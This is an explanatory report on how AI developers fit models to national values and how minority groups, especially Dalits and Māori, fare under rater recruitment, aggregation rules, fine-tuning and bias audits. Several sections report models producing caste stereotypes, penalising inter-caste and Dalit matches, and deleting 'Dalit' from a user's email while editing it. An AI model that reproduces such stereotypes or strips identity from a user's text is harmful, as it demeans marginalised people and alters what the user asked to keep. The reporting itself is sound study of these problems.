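Leaving out the default answers also means that each person's score depends on very few choices. If the requests were evenly divided among the dimensions, an American saw about seven for each and had about three left without the default answers. An average of three choices varies a good deal by chance, so some of the differences between people are noise. But many people in every country still leaned towards survival values when the researchers included the default answers, so the models were missing a real part of the population.

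### Raters can choose only from what they see

This clustering limits what a developer can learn from raters. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement and the model drafts four secular replies, a religious rater can't show that they would have preferred one that mentioned faith. When a model wrote each answer separately, as is usual, only 15 percent of the sets of four included a traditional answer. The share rose to 60 percent when the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values.

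To test whether this matters for training, the researchers tried to make a small Llama model more traditional. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers in the training data and later judged the results. After training on the usual sets, the model gave a more traditional answer than the original in 49 percent of comparisons, which is no improvement. After training on the varied sets, it did so in 81 percent.

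Zhang and colleagues used the new method for Community Alignment. In two rounds in 2025, 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Raters talked to the model about something important to them and chose the answer they personally preferred. They also explained many of their choices.

Unlike the survey's nationally representative sample, these raters were meant to match each country's generative AI users in age, gender and education. For ethnicity, the researchers used census or similar figures because they had no ethnicity data for AI users. The recruiting company had trouble meeting these targets.

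- All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked their explanations in English.
- People over 55 often struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, and many did not finish.
- In India, 69 percent of the raters were men, and more than 80 percent had completed some form of higher education.
- The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks.

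The researchers recruited more people from the groups they had missed, then selected 2,215 raters whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity was closer to the targets. They could not do this for education, and they warn against treating the selection as fully representative.

The ethnic categories also limit what "balanced" means. In India they are Indo-Aryan and Dravidian, both names of language families, and other. A Brahmin and a Dalit from the same northern village both count as Indo-Aryan, so the selection could match its targets with hardly any Dalits in it. France has no official statistics on ethnicity, so the researchers distinguished only between immigrants and non-immigrants there. This puts the French-born grandchildren of Algerian immigrants in the same category as everyone else born in France.

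### Experts and India's languages

According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote and reviewed the 2,278 questions in IndQA, the company's test of Indian culture. The questions cover ten subjects, including food, history, law and ethics, religion and everyday life.

An expert writes a question in an Indian language, along with an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. The expert also decides how much each point is worth. Other experts review the question, and a model later grades answers against the list.

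OpenAI chose India because about a billion people there don't use English as their primary language and because it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The test covers ten of India's 22 official languages, as well as English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI says it added Hinglish because people often switch between languages in conversation, but it doesn't say why it chose the other languages.

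Size alone can't explain which languages the test leaves out. Urdu had about 51 million native speakers in the 2011 census, more than Kannada, Odia, Malayalam or Punjabi, but it is not in the test. Neither are Santali and Bodo, the two official languages spoken mainly by tribal communities.

OpenAI found the experts through partners it doesn't name. The experts had to speak the language natively, know English and know a subject deeply. Those it describes include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster, a scholar of Kannada and a professor who specializes in Odishan temples. One is a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity, so questions about caste may have entered IndQA through individual experts' interests. OpenAI doesn't report the experts' caste, religion, age or income.

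For many questions, experts are the right people to ask. A survey of 3,000 Indians would be a poor way to learn why a temple in Odisha has a certain layout. But on ethics and everyday life, experts may describe what they think people should do, or what people like themselves do. With about nine questions per expert, the answer treated as correct for a whole language community may come from one person and a few reviewers.

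OpenAI also tested each question on its strongest models at the time, such as GPT-4o and o3, and kept only those that most of the models got wrong. This leaves room to measure progress, but the remaining questions aren't a cross-section of what Indians ask or care about. A model could do badly on IndQA and still give most people good everyday advice, or improve its score without giving better everyday advice.

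### Who is missing

Combining these methods doesn't necessarily include the people each one misses. A Santali-speaking farmer in Jharkhand without an internet connection may have a counterpart, described in Hindi or English, among NVIDIA's personas. But she is unlikely to be among YouGov's respondents or Meta's raters, and IndQA has no questions in her language.

| Method | Who or what is missing | Why |
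|---|---|---|
| Census: the Indian personas | People's own opinions | A language model writes the goals and tastes |
| | Today's young adults | The census dates from 2011 |
| | Caste and tribe, and religion in the public release | NVIDIA left out these fields |
| Survey: World Values Survey | People in care homes and dormitories | The survey covers private households |
| | People who refuse or don't speak the questionnaire's languages | They can't or won't give an interview |
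| Survey: KorNAT | Foreign residents | Only citizens could answer |
| | Koreans who are offline, and many with little schooling | The survey ran on an online platform |
| Raters: Community Alignment | People who don't use AI | The targets for age, gender and education describe AI users |
| | People without English, and many over 55 | The instructions were in English and the software was hard to use |
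| Experts: IndQA | Speakers of Urdu, Santali and ten other official languages | OpenAI did not include these languages |
| | People without recognized expertise or English | OpenAI required both |

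## What fitting a model to a national population does to minority views

A developer who reaches every group in a country still has to turn the groups' preferences into answers. Suppose group A makes up 70 percent of the population, group B 20 percent and group C 10 percent. Users ask what to do about a widowed parent who can no longer live alone. Answer X is to pay for a carer, and answer Y is to take the parent in. In A, 80 percent of people prefer X, compared with 30 percent in B and 10 percent in C.

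Suppose groups A, B and C make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of a country's population, and 80 percent of A, 30 percent of B and 10 percent of C prefer answer X. Nationally, 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 63 percent prefer X. A model trained to please the average person therefore always answers X, which suits 80 percent of A but only 10 percent of C. Better data would not help C, because the developer has already counted all its members correctly.

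If the developer gives the three groups equal weight instead, support for X falls to (80 + 30 + 10) ÷ 3 = 40 percent, and the model always answers Y. That answer matches the view of 90 percent of group C but only 20 percent of group A.

### Five rules and what each group gets

Suppose a model answers X with probability q, and a share p of a group prefers X. The chance that the model gives a random member of the group the answer they prefer is q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p). The table lists this chance as the group's agreement with the model.

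| Rule | How often the model answers X | A | B | C | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please the average person | Always | 80% | 30% | 10% | 63% |
| Weight the groups equally | Never | 20% | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| Match the national distribution | 63% of the time | 58% | 45% | 40% | 53% |
| Maximize the worst-off group's agreement | Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer by group | Always for A, never for B and C | 80% | 70% | 90% | 79% |

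Each rule has its own formula and its own drawback.

- Pleasing the average person. The developer multiplies each group's agreement by its share of the population, adds up the results and picks the q that gives the highest total. The total rises or falls in a straight line with q, so the best q is always 0 or 1. A side with 51 percent support gets every answer, just as a side with 99 percent would.
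- Weighting the groups equally. The formula is the same, except that each group counts for a third. The result depends on who draws the groups. If a statistics office merges B and C into one category called "minorities", 23 percent of that category prefer X. The average of the two remaining groups is then about 52 percent, and the model goes back to answering X.
- Matching the national distribution. The developer sets q to the national share, 0.63. The minority view now appears in 37 percent of answers, but chance decides who gets it. Two sisters who ask about the same mother may get opposite advice.
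- Maximizing the worst-off group's agreement. The developer picks the q that makes the lowest group's agreement as high as possible. A's agreement is 0.2 + 0.6q and C's is 0.9 − 0.8q, and the two meet at q = 0.5. But a coin toss gives every group 50 percent whatever its members think. On a question with two answers, this rule always leads to a coin toss if most of one group prefer X and most of another prefer Y, even if one of the groups has only a hundred members.
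- Answering by group. The developer sets a separate q for each group, 1 if most of its members prefer X and 0 if most prefer Y. This gives the highest agreement overall, but the model has to know which group the user belongs to.

Users rarely say which group they belong to, so a model would often have to guess from a name, a dialect or a place. If it recognizes 60 percent of C's members and mistakes the rest for members of A, C's agreement falls from 90 percent to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 percent.

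Correctly guessing a user's group can also do harm. The three in ten members of B who prefer X would never get it, because the model would treat them as typical of their group. A model could avoid guessing by asking users which group they belong to, but some people have good reasons not to tell a chatbot their ethnicity or religion. It could also present both answers, but someone would still have to decide which answers are worth presenting.

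The best rule depends on the product. A tool that simulates an opinion poll should match the distribution of views in the population, but someone who asks once for advice about their own mother does not benefit from 37 percent of other users getting different advice.

### Narrow majorities and discarded answers

Developers can train a chatbot on raters' preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually fit a reward model, which predicts the answers raters will prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which slightly more than half of the raters prefer one of two answers. In its basic form, RLHF produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. If a few raters change sides and the majority reverses, the model always gives the other answer.

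Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which makes the effect less extreme. But the starting model already favors some views over others, so the penalty doesn't necessarily help a minority.

Training of this kind can also discard answers that most people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia in 1963, so people in different regions can reasonably give different years. A reward model that keeps only the winning answer would drop the other.

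Malaysians also disagree along regional and ethnic lines about current policy. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 youth survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian pollster, in which 49 percent supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48 percent preferred equal treatment. Support for the privileges was 73 percent among Malay respondents, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia wanted equal treatment.

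In their own experiment, the researchers drew topics from Malaysian forums and social media and had language models write three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three of 20 participants judged each set of answers and could accept any number of them. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges. Picking a single winner for each prompt made one answer position look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14, but the three positions had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.

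The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The researchers also assigned prompts without regard to ethnicity or region and had too few participants to compare groups. The experiment does show that people often find several answers acceptable, and that a method that records only the winning answer loses this information.

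### What fine-tuning did to six models

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tests the effects of fine-tuning a model on survey answers from many countries. The study uses six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and World Values Survey data for 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Bolivia, Russia and the United States.

The models had to answer 31 survey questions in the role of real respondents, 80 from each country. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the researchers worded each question in three ways. They trained the models on the answers of 20 other people per country, about 24,000 examples. They also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian data.

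They scored the models on two measures.

- Alignment is the similarity between the model's answer and the real person's answer. On questions with ordered options, a near miss earns partial credit. If there are four options and the model is one step away, it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 67 out of 100.
- Diversity is the average difference between the model's answers for two people from different countries. A score of 0 means that the model gives everyone the same answer.

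Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but lowered their diversity scores from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity. The lowest diversity score, 0.5, came from a Gemma model trained without the American and Australian data.

Much of the gain in alignment came from majority anchoring, the tendency to give the most common human answer more often than people do. People gave that answer 50 percent of the time. The models gave it about 40 percent of the time before training and 48 to 58 percent of the time after training on the full data, with five of the six ending up above the human figure. People's answers covered 3.6 options per question on average, while the models' answers covered 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards.

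A minority view can disappear without the majority view replacing it, because the models did not always choose the most popular option. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for everyone. On attendance at religious services, one Qwen model favoured an option that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

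Part of the gap between models and people comes from the test method. The researchers always took the model's single most probable answer, so a model could not show that similar people disagree. Their alignment measure, like KorNAT's scoring, also tends to favour a model that doesn't reflect such disagreement. But Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested the models the same way before and after training, so the method alone can't explain the fall in diversity.

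The researchers suggest that fine-tuning compresses a model's representation of culture into a narrow part of its network. For every question, they recorded the 100 most active units in each layer before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, fewer than a tenth of the units in the first set were also in the second. This fits their explanation, but they do not present it as proof of the cause.

### From differences between countries to groups within one

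The diversity score compares people in different countries, so it is only indirect evidence about groups within a country. It still limits how much the model's answers can vary within countries, because its answers for two Nigerians can't differ by more than the sum of their differences from its answer for a Bolivian. The average difference within countries is therefore at most about twice the average difference between countries. For the Gemma model that scored 0.5, the average within countries is at most about 1, so the model had almost stopped distinguishing between people from the same country. For a model that scored 10, the limit is about 20, so its answers for people from the same country could still differ meaningfully.

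In a section on marginalization, the researchers write that fine-tuning severely disrupted alignment with one group of Nigerians across all model families, but their detailed results are more mixed.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all 14 countries | Trained without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
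| Mistral | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |

The scores measure alignment with the Nigerians whom the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, alignment fell clearly in two models, barely changed in one and rose in three. It fell in all six only when the researchers left out the American and Australian data. This is surprising, since one might expect a model trained on less Western data to suit Nigerians better.

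"Minority" also has an unusual meaning here, because the prompts didn't specify ethnicity, religion or language. The results therefore can't show whether the Tiv or the Kanuri lost more than the Hausa. They do show that the average can rise while some people in a country lose, which is a good reason for a developer to check each group separately.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested only fine-tuning on example answers. Training on raters' preferences may have a different effect on diversity.

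### Does a country have one culture or several?

Fitting a model to "Nigerian values" makes most sense if Nigerians share a single set of values with some individual variation. Researchers can test this with cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s. They ask people questions without assuming which answers are correct, then calculate how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate. A single pattern explains most of the agreement if everyone draws on one culture, while if there are two cultures, people agree within each group but not across groups.

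Researchers summarize the table of correlations between people's answers with numbers called eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the agreement one pattern accounts for. They usually look for a ratio of at least 3 to 1 between the largest eigenvalue and the next before they speak of a shared culture. Suppose ten people answer a questionnaire and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 5.5 and the next is 0.5, a ratio of 11 to 1. If the ten people instead form two camps of five, with correlations of 0.5 inside each camp and zero between them, the two largest eigenvalues are both 3. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and no single pattern describes the group.

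Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 domains, such as religion, corruption and migration. They sorted the countries beforehand by ethnic fractionalization, the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, instead of using the theory to decide which countries have one culture. Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany, with values from 0.01 to 0.17, counted as "single-culture". The United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru, with values from 0.49 to 0.66, counted as "multi-culture". The country with groups A, B and C would have a value of 0.46.

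The index describes ethnic groups around the year 2000 and doesn't measure values. People in an ethnically uniform country may still disagree deeply about religion, and those in a mixed country may agree about corruption.

The researchers then used six prompts to ask ten language models how someone from each country would answer, and analysed these 60 sets of answers separately from the human ones. They compared the consensus answers of models and people, and how much of the agreement a single pattern explained for each group.

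| Domain | Countries | Consensus answers that matched | Agreement among models minus agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | Single-culture | 80% | +17.6 points |
| | Multi-culture | 100% | +16.7 points |
| Corruption | Single-culture | 88% | +12.1 points |
| | Multi-culture | 80% | +22.8 points |
| Science and technology | Single-culture | 48% | +15.0 points |
| | Multi-culture | 36% | +20.2 points |
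| Happiness and well-being | Single-culture | 36% | −30.5 points |
| | Multi-culture | 44% | −3.1 points |

On religion in the five diverse countries, the models matched the human consensus on every question but agreed with one another more than people did. A developer who checked only the consensus answers would find a perfect match and miss the reduced disagreement. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that mostly differed from the human consensus.

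The models' answers agreed more than people's did in 10 of the 12 domains for the diverse countries and in 8 for the others. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between the two sets of countries was statistically significant only for happiness and well-being. The questions in that domain are about whether people have gone without food, medicine or shelter, so they measure living conditions more than values. The results therefore give little support to the idea that models understate disagreement more for ethnically diverse countries than for others.

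The prompts also cause some of the extra agreement. Asking how "someone from Peru" would answer encourages a model to give the typical answer, and the researchers did not ask the models to imagine Peruvians of different ages, classes or regions.

The theory poses its own risk to minorities because it gives each respondent a "competence" score for how closely their answers follow the consensus. In a national analysis, a woman in group C whose views are normal among her own people would get a low score, as if she knew little about her own culture. Running the test on the human answers first would help developers avoid this mistake, since a low ratio is evidence against fitting the model to a single national consensus.

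### Measuring the gaps between groups

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured how well models match different groups. It put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean that a model gave exactly the same answers as a person.

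The models matched better-educated, richer and less religious people more closely. Muslims scored lowest of any group, at 0.035 below average. On a ten-point question, this puts them about a third of a point further from the models' answers than the average respondent. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. People who found it hardest to live on their income scored 0.039 lower than those who found it easiest.

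Unexpectedly, people living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than city dwellers, and people who spent little or no time online scored above average.

The gap between countries was larger than any gap between social groups. Swedes scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics barely changed the ranking. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. Together they explained 28 to 43 percent. A developer who localizes a model can therefore correct a real gap between countries and still serve people within a country unequally.

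Wightman and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models without naming a country, so their results describe the gaps that exist before localization. They also pooled each group across countries, so the figure for Muslims combines families who have lived in Bulgaria for centuries with recent immigrants to Sweden. Some of the questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and the researchers think this may explain part of the gap for religious people.

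*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with public opinion, both models scored about 95 on questions that did not mention religion and about 90 on those that did.

For India, the researchers also tested how the models portray religious groups. They gave GPT-4o mini a favourable and an unfavourable scenario about a group and asked which was more plausible. They converted its choices into chess-style ratings and subtracted the rating of the favourable scenarios from that of the unfavourable ones. Shia Muslims had the least favourable result, at +28.9, followed by Sunni Muslims (+23.3), Jains (+16.8) and Parsis (+16.5). Hindus had the most favourable, at −13.0.

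Group size alone doesn't explain these results, since Sikhs (−9.3) and Christians (−5.0) are minorities in India and also came out favourably. The test also doesn't measure agreement. A model could give Shia families advice that suits them and still treat unflattering stories about them as plausible, so a developer needs to check both.

### Training methods that protect minority preferences

In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer fits a separate reward model to each group's preferences, then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this method works badly for small groups. In one of their experiments, the minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

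The error in a reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group that supplies 1 percent of the data gets estimates about ten times less precise than the whole dataset would allow. Training meant to help the worst-off group then relies on poor estimates of what its members want.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's data to learn the traits that all groups care about. The developer then estimates only how much weight each group gives to each trait, which takes fewer examples. They tested this on film reviews, where the majority wanted short texts and the minority wanted short, positive ones. They also tested it on maths problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

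| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared traits | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| If the developer knew the true preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

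Sharing helped the smallest minorities most. On the maths problems, sharing did worse than separate models once the minority supplied 15 percent of the data. The groups were simulated, the researchers knew who belonged to which group, and the preferences were about style. If C's view of family duty is the opposite of A's, there may be less to share.

Other methods change later steps in training. Developers often rate each answer relative to a batch of others. Suppose A's reward model gives scores between 6 and 9, and C's between 2 and 4. In a mixed batch, even C's favorite answer looks poor. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing each answer only with the scores of its own preference group, so that C's 4 counts as a success.

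*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model already favours the majority, the penalty pulls every user's answers back towards the majority. The paper proposes separate starting models for majority and minority users, which again requires the developer to sort people into groups.

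*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general reward model to one population in two steps. The method first removes comparisons on which the population's raters agree with the general model, since these add little. It then gives less weight to the remaining comparisons with the biggest disagreement. In the basic version, if the general model scores the rejected answer 2 points above the preferred one, the comparison counts for e⁻², or about 14 percent, of its normal weight.

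Tests of the new method covered seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. With one of the two reward models, ordinary fine-tuning predicted the raters' choices correctly 62.1 percent of the time on average, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4 percent. In Mexico, one version raised the figure from 60.9 to 67.7 percent.

The average gain is a poor guide to how well a model captures the preferences that set a population apart. On comparisons where the raters disagreed with the general model, ordinary fine-tuning was right 27.4 percent of the time and the best version 28.7 percent. Filtering without the weights reached 63.0 percent on these comparisons, but only 46.9 percent on all comparisons. Oh and colleagues regard very high accuracy on the disputed comparisons as a possible sign of bias, and they argue that large disagreements are more likely to be errors.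 This is reasonable when raters are careless, but a minority may also disagree strongly because it holds a different view, and the method would then give that view the least weight. The "minorities" in the study are whole countries, so the researchers did not test the method on groups within a country.

Kim and colleagues offer a method that, unlike those above, doesn't need to sort people or their preferences into groups. For each answer, they find the rival that does best against it and the share of raters who still prefer the answer to that rival. This share is an upper limit on how many people can have the answer as their favourite. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit. This would reproduce the 63 to 37 split between X and Y exactly, but with more than two answers it can only approximate people's favourites, because populations with different favourites can produce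 identical comparisons.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure how well a system served each film's supporters, they divided the film's share of recommendations by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest result as the system's score. Standard training scored 0 because it never recommended some people's favourites, while the new method scored 0.49. But people preferred standard training's recommendations to a randomly chosen film 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the new method's. Kim and colleagues prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. No rule can guarantee that every answer is chosen in at least some fixed proportion to its support and also always choose the answer that beats each rival by a majority whenever one exists.

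With a small language model, the gains ranged from negligible to moderate. When raters differed over the style of answers, the proportionality score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 with almost no loss in overall preference. When they differed over the level of expertise, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The method uses only people's favourite answers, so it can't find a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

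None of these methods can learn a preference that raters can't express by choosing among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce this problem in Community Alignment.

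## How minority groups contest the choice

Training methods that protect minority preferences still leave the developer to decide which groups to protect and what counts as their view. Some groups have challenged this. Dalits in India, whom the caste system historically treated as untouchable, want widely used models to treat them fairly. Māori broadcasters in New Zealand built their own speech tools so that they could control the data. Other people want their voices or writing kept out of models.

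These demands can conflict. Suppose a minority radio station holds 1,000 hours of recordings in a language that the national chatbot barely understands. If the station gives the recordings to the developer, the chatbot will improve, but the station loses control over how they are used. If it builds its own tool, it keeps control, but the chatbot that schools and clinics use will still barely understand the language. If it refuses to let anyone train on the recordings, nobody can use them to imitate the speakers or monitor their language, but the speakers get neither a better chatbot nor a tool from the station.

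### Tests of caste bias

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, then compared the characters with the 2011 census. When the researchers simply asked for a story, the model heavily favoured people officially classed as General, meaning those outside the categories for disadvantaged castes and tribes. In stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh, their share of the characters was 57 percentage points higher than their share of the population.

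Asking for "another" or "a different" story sometimes pushed General castes below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha, but in Uttar Pradesh they were still overrepresented by as much as 43 points in birth stories. The extra stories about tribal people in Odisha often called them "Tribal" without naming a tribe. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model turns a small majority in its training data into near-total dominance, much like majority anchoring, but they couldn't inspect the data to confirm this.

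*DECASTE*, by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, tested which traits nine models associate with each caste by giving them pairs of names and a list of words to divide between them. In the paper's example, a model made Usha Bansal the scientist, dentist and financial analyst, and Pinki Ahirwar the manual scavenger, plumber and construction worker. A model warned against generalizing when asked directly whether Dalits or Brahmins use drugs, but when asked to invent a person from each group and then identify whose neighbourhood had more drug use, it chose the Dalit's.

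*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with indirect cues, such as a sacred thread that signals a Brahmin. The text didn't give enough information to answer the questions, so the right response was "unknown". The bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses fit the stereotype. If a model guesses on 80 of 100 questions and 70 of those guesses are stereotypical, it scores 0.8 × (2 × 70/80 − 1) = 0.60.

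That was the average caste score for the eight open models. The researchers then added an instruction to be fair and five worked examples.

| Trait the cue signals | Average bias score | With the instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Wealth or poverty | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Region | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Closed models did better without the extra help, with caste scores of 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Only ten people in India checked the caste cues, so the exact scores are less certain than the large gap between caste and other traits.

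Models can also remove references to caste that a writer wants to include. In *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026), David Sathuluri asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to polish professional texts. Gemini deleted "Dalit" from an email that introduced its writer as "a Dalit researcher". Claude kept the word in one text and dropped it from another, while Grok was more likely to keep it. The audit was small, so the differences between the models may partly be due to chance. But a developer who tries to reduce bias by making models avoid caste could make these deletions more common.

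### When majority opinion is the problem

In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested models as matchmakers. They took 200 real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site and made 25 versions of each, changing only caste and income. Five models rated every version for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a 25-year-old with a stated caste and a traditional family.

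Matches within a caste scored up to about 30 percent higher than matches between castes, and the models added a further penalty for Dalits. BharatGPT, an Indian model built for Indian languages and settings, also gave Dalits lower ratings, so building a model in India didn't by itself remove this bias.

A developer could defend some of these ratings as accurate, since the prompt asked for the view of someone from a traditional family. Only about 5 percent of marriages in a 2012 Indian survey crossed caste lines, so a model that predicts family disapproval may often be right. But a model that repeats this prediction as advice adds to the pressure on couples. Representing Dalits in proportion to their population wouldn't remove that pressure, because other Indians could still outvote them on whom a Dalit should marry.

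Inclusion on equal terms therefore needs a standard other than majority opinion. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), named after the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, uses constitutional values to steer a model's answers as it generates them. Tests on several models showed less caste bias. India's constitution abolishes untouchability and forbids caste discrimination, so in this case a state doctrine protects a minority better than an opinion survey might.

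### How developers have responded

In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-5 chose the stereotypical caste in 76 percent of 105 fill-in-the-blank sentences. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the findings. A month later, the company released IndQA, but Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India's languages* does not list caste as a separate subject.

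Some of the criticism comes from inside the industry. Microsoft researchers worked on the story study, and IBM researchers worked on DECASTE. At India's 2026 AI summit, Microsoft's Kalika Bali argued that Western models largely fail to recognize caste because different social realities shaped their data, as Outlook India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) reports. But a company can employ researchers who find bias without changing its products.

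The Center for the Study of Organized Hate wants developers to publish the results of caste tests, submit to independent audits and design the tests with Dalit and Bahujan scholars. ("Bahujan" refers to the majority of Indians who belong to historically marginalized castes.) India has no binding requirement for any of this. Campaigners have mostly relied on research and the press, which can embarrass developers but can't compel them to act. Many of these tests also require caste labels, and NVIDIA left caste out of its Indian personas.

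### Te Hiku Media and control of Māori data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, wanted tools to transcribe its archive. Funding for this work came out of claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Mahelona (2022) writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that a tribunal agreed in 1986 that the Māori language was a taonga, or treasure. Later claims concerned Māori rights to radio spectrum, and one over 4G frequencies funded Te Hiku's speech recognition research.

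NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded their voices. It then held a public campaign to reach children, middle-aged people and second-language learners. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and supplied over 300 hours of speech. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting system transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy and mixed Māori and English speech with 82 percent accuracy.

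The group publishes its terms as the Kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. The guardian depends on the tool.

| Material | Guardian | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings people share through the Rongo app | Te Hiku | Improving its services and its pronunciation and speech models |
| Recordings people submit to Kaituhi, a transcription tool | Whoever submits them | Sharing within the guardian's organization, or improving Te Hiku's speech tools, as the customs attached to the data allow |
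| The speech tools themselves | Te Hiku | Uses that Te Hiku's terms permit |

Te Hiku Media prohibits any use of the Rongo recordings that conflicts with the licence's values, tikanga (Māori custom) or the revival and protection of the language. Users of Te Hiku's tools must also follow the principles Mahelona sets out, which include building Māori capability and returning benefits to the community that supplied the data.

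The licence is stricter than ordinary open-source terms, which let anyone reuse the material for almost any purpose. Restricting access can slow useful work, including work by Māori developers outside Te Hiku. In *Papa Reo API*, Te Hiku Media answers that colonization has already held back Māori development and that opening its tools and data to everyone would allow a digital form of colonization.

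Te Hiku's control also has limits. The licence covers what Te Hiku holds, but companies can find Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on internet audio that included Māori, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points to the group's criticism of Whisper as a case of colonization. Te Hiku also depends partly on the state. New Zealand's government funds Papa Reo, a seven-year project that also aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

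Te Hiku's licence applies ideas similar to the four CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019.

- Collective benefit. Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control. They should be able to govern the data, including data that others hold.
- Responsibility. Those who use the data should show how this supports the people it comes from.
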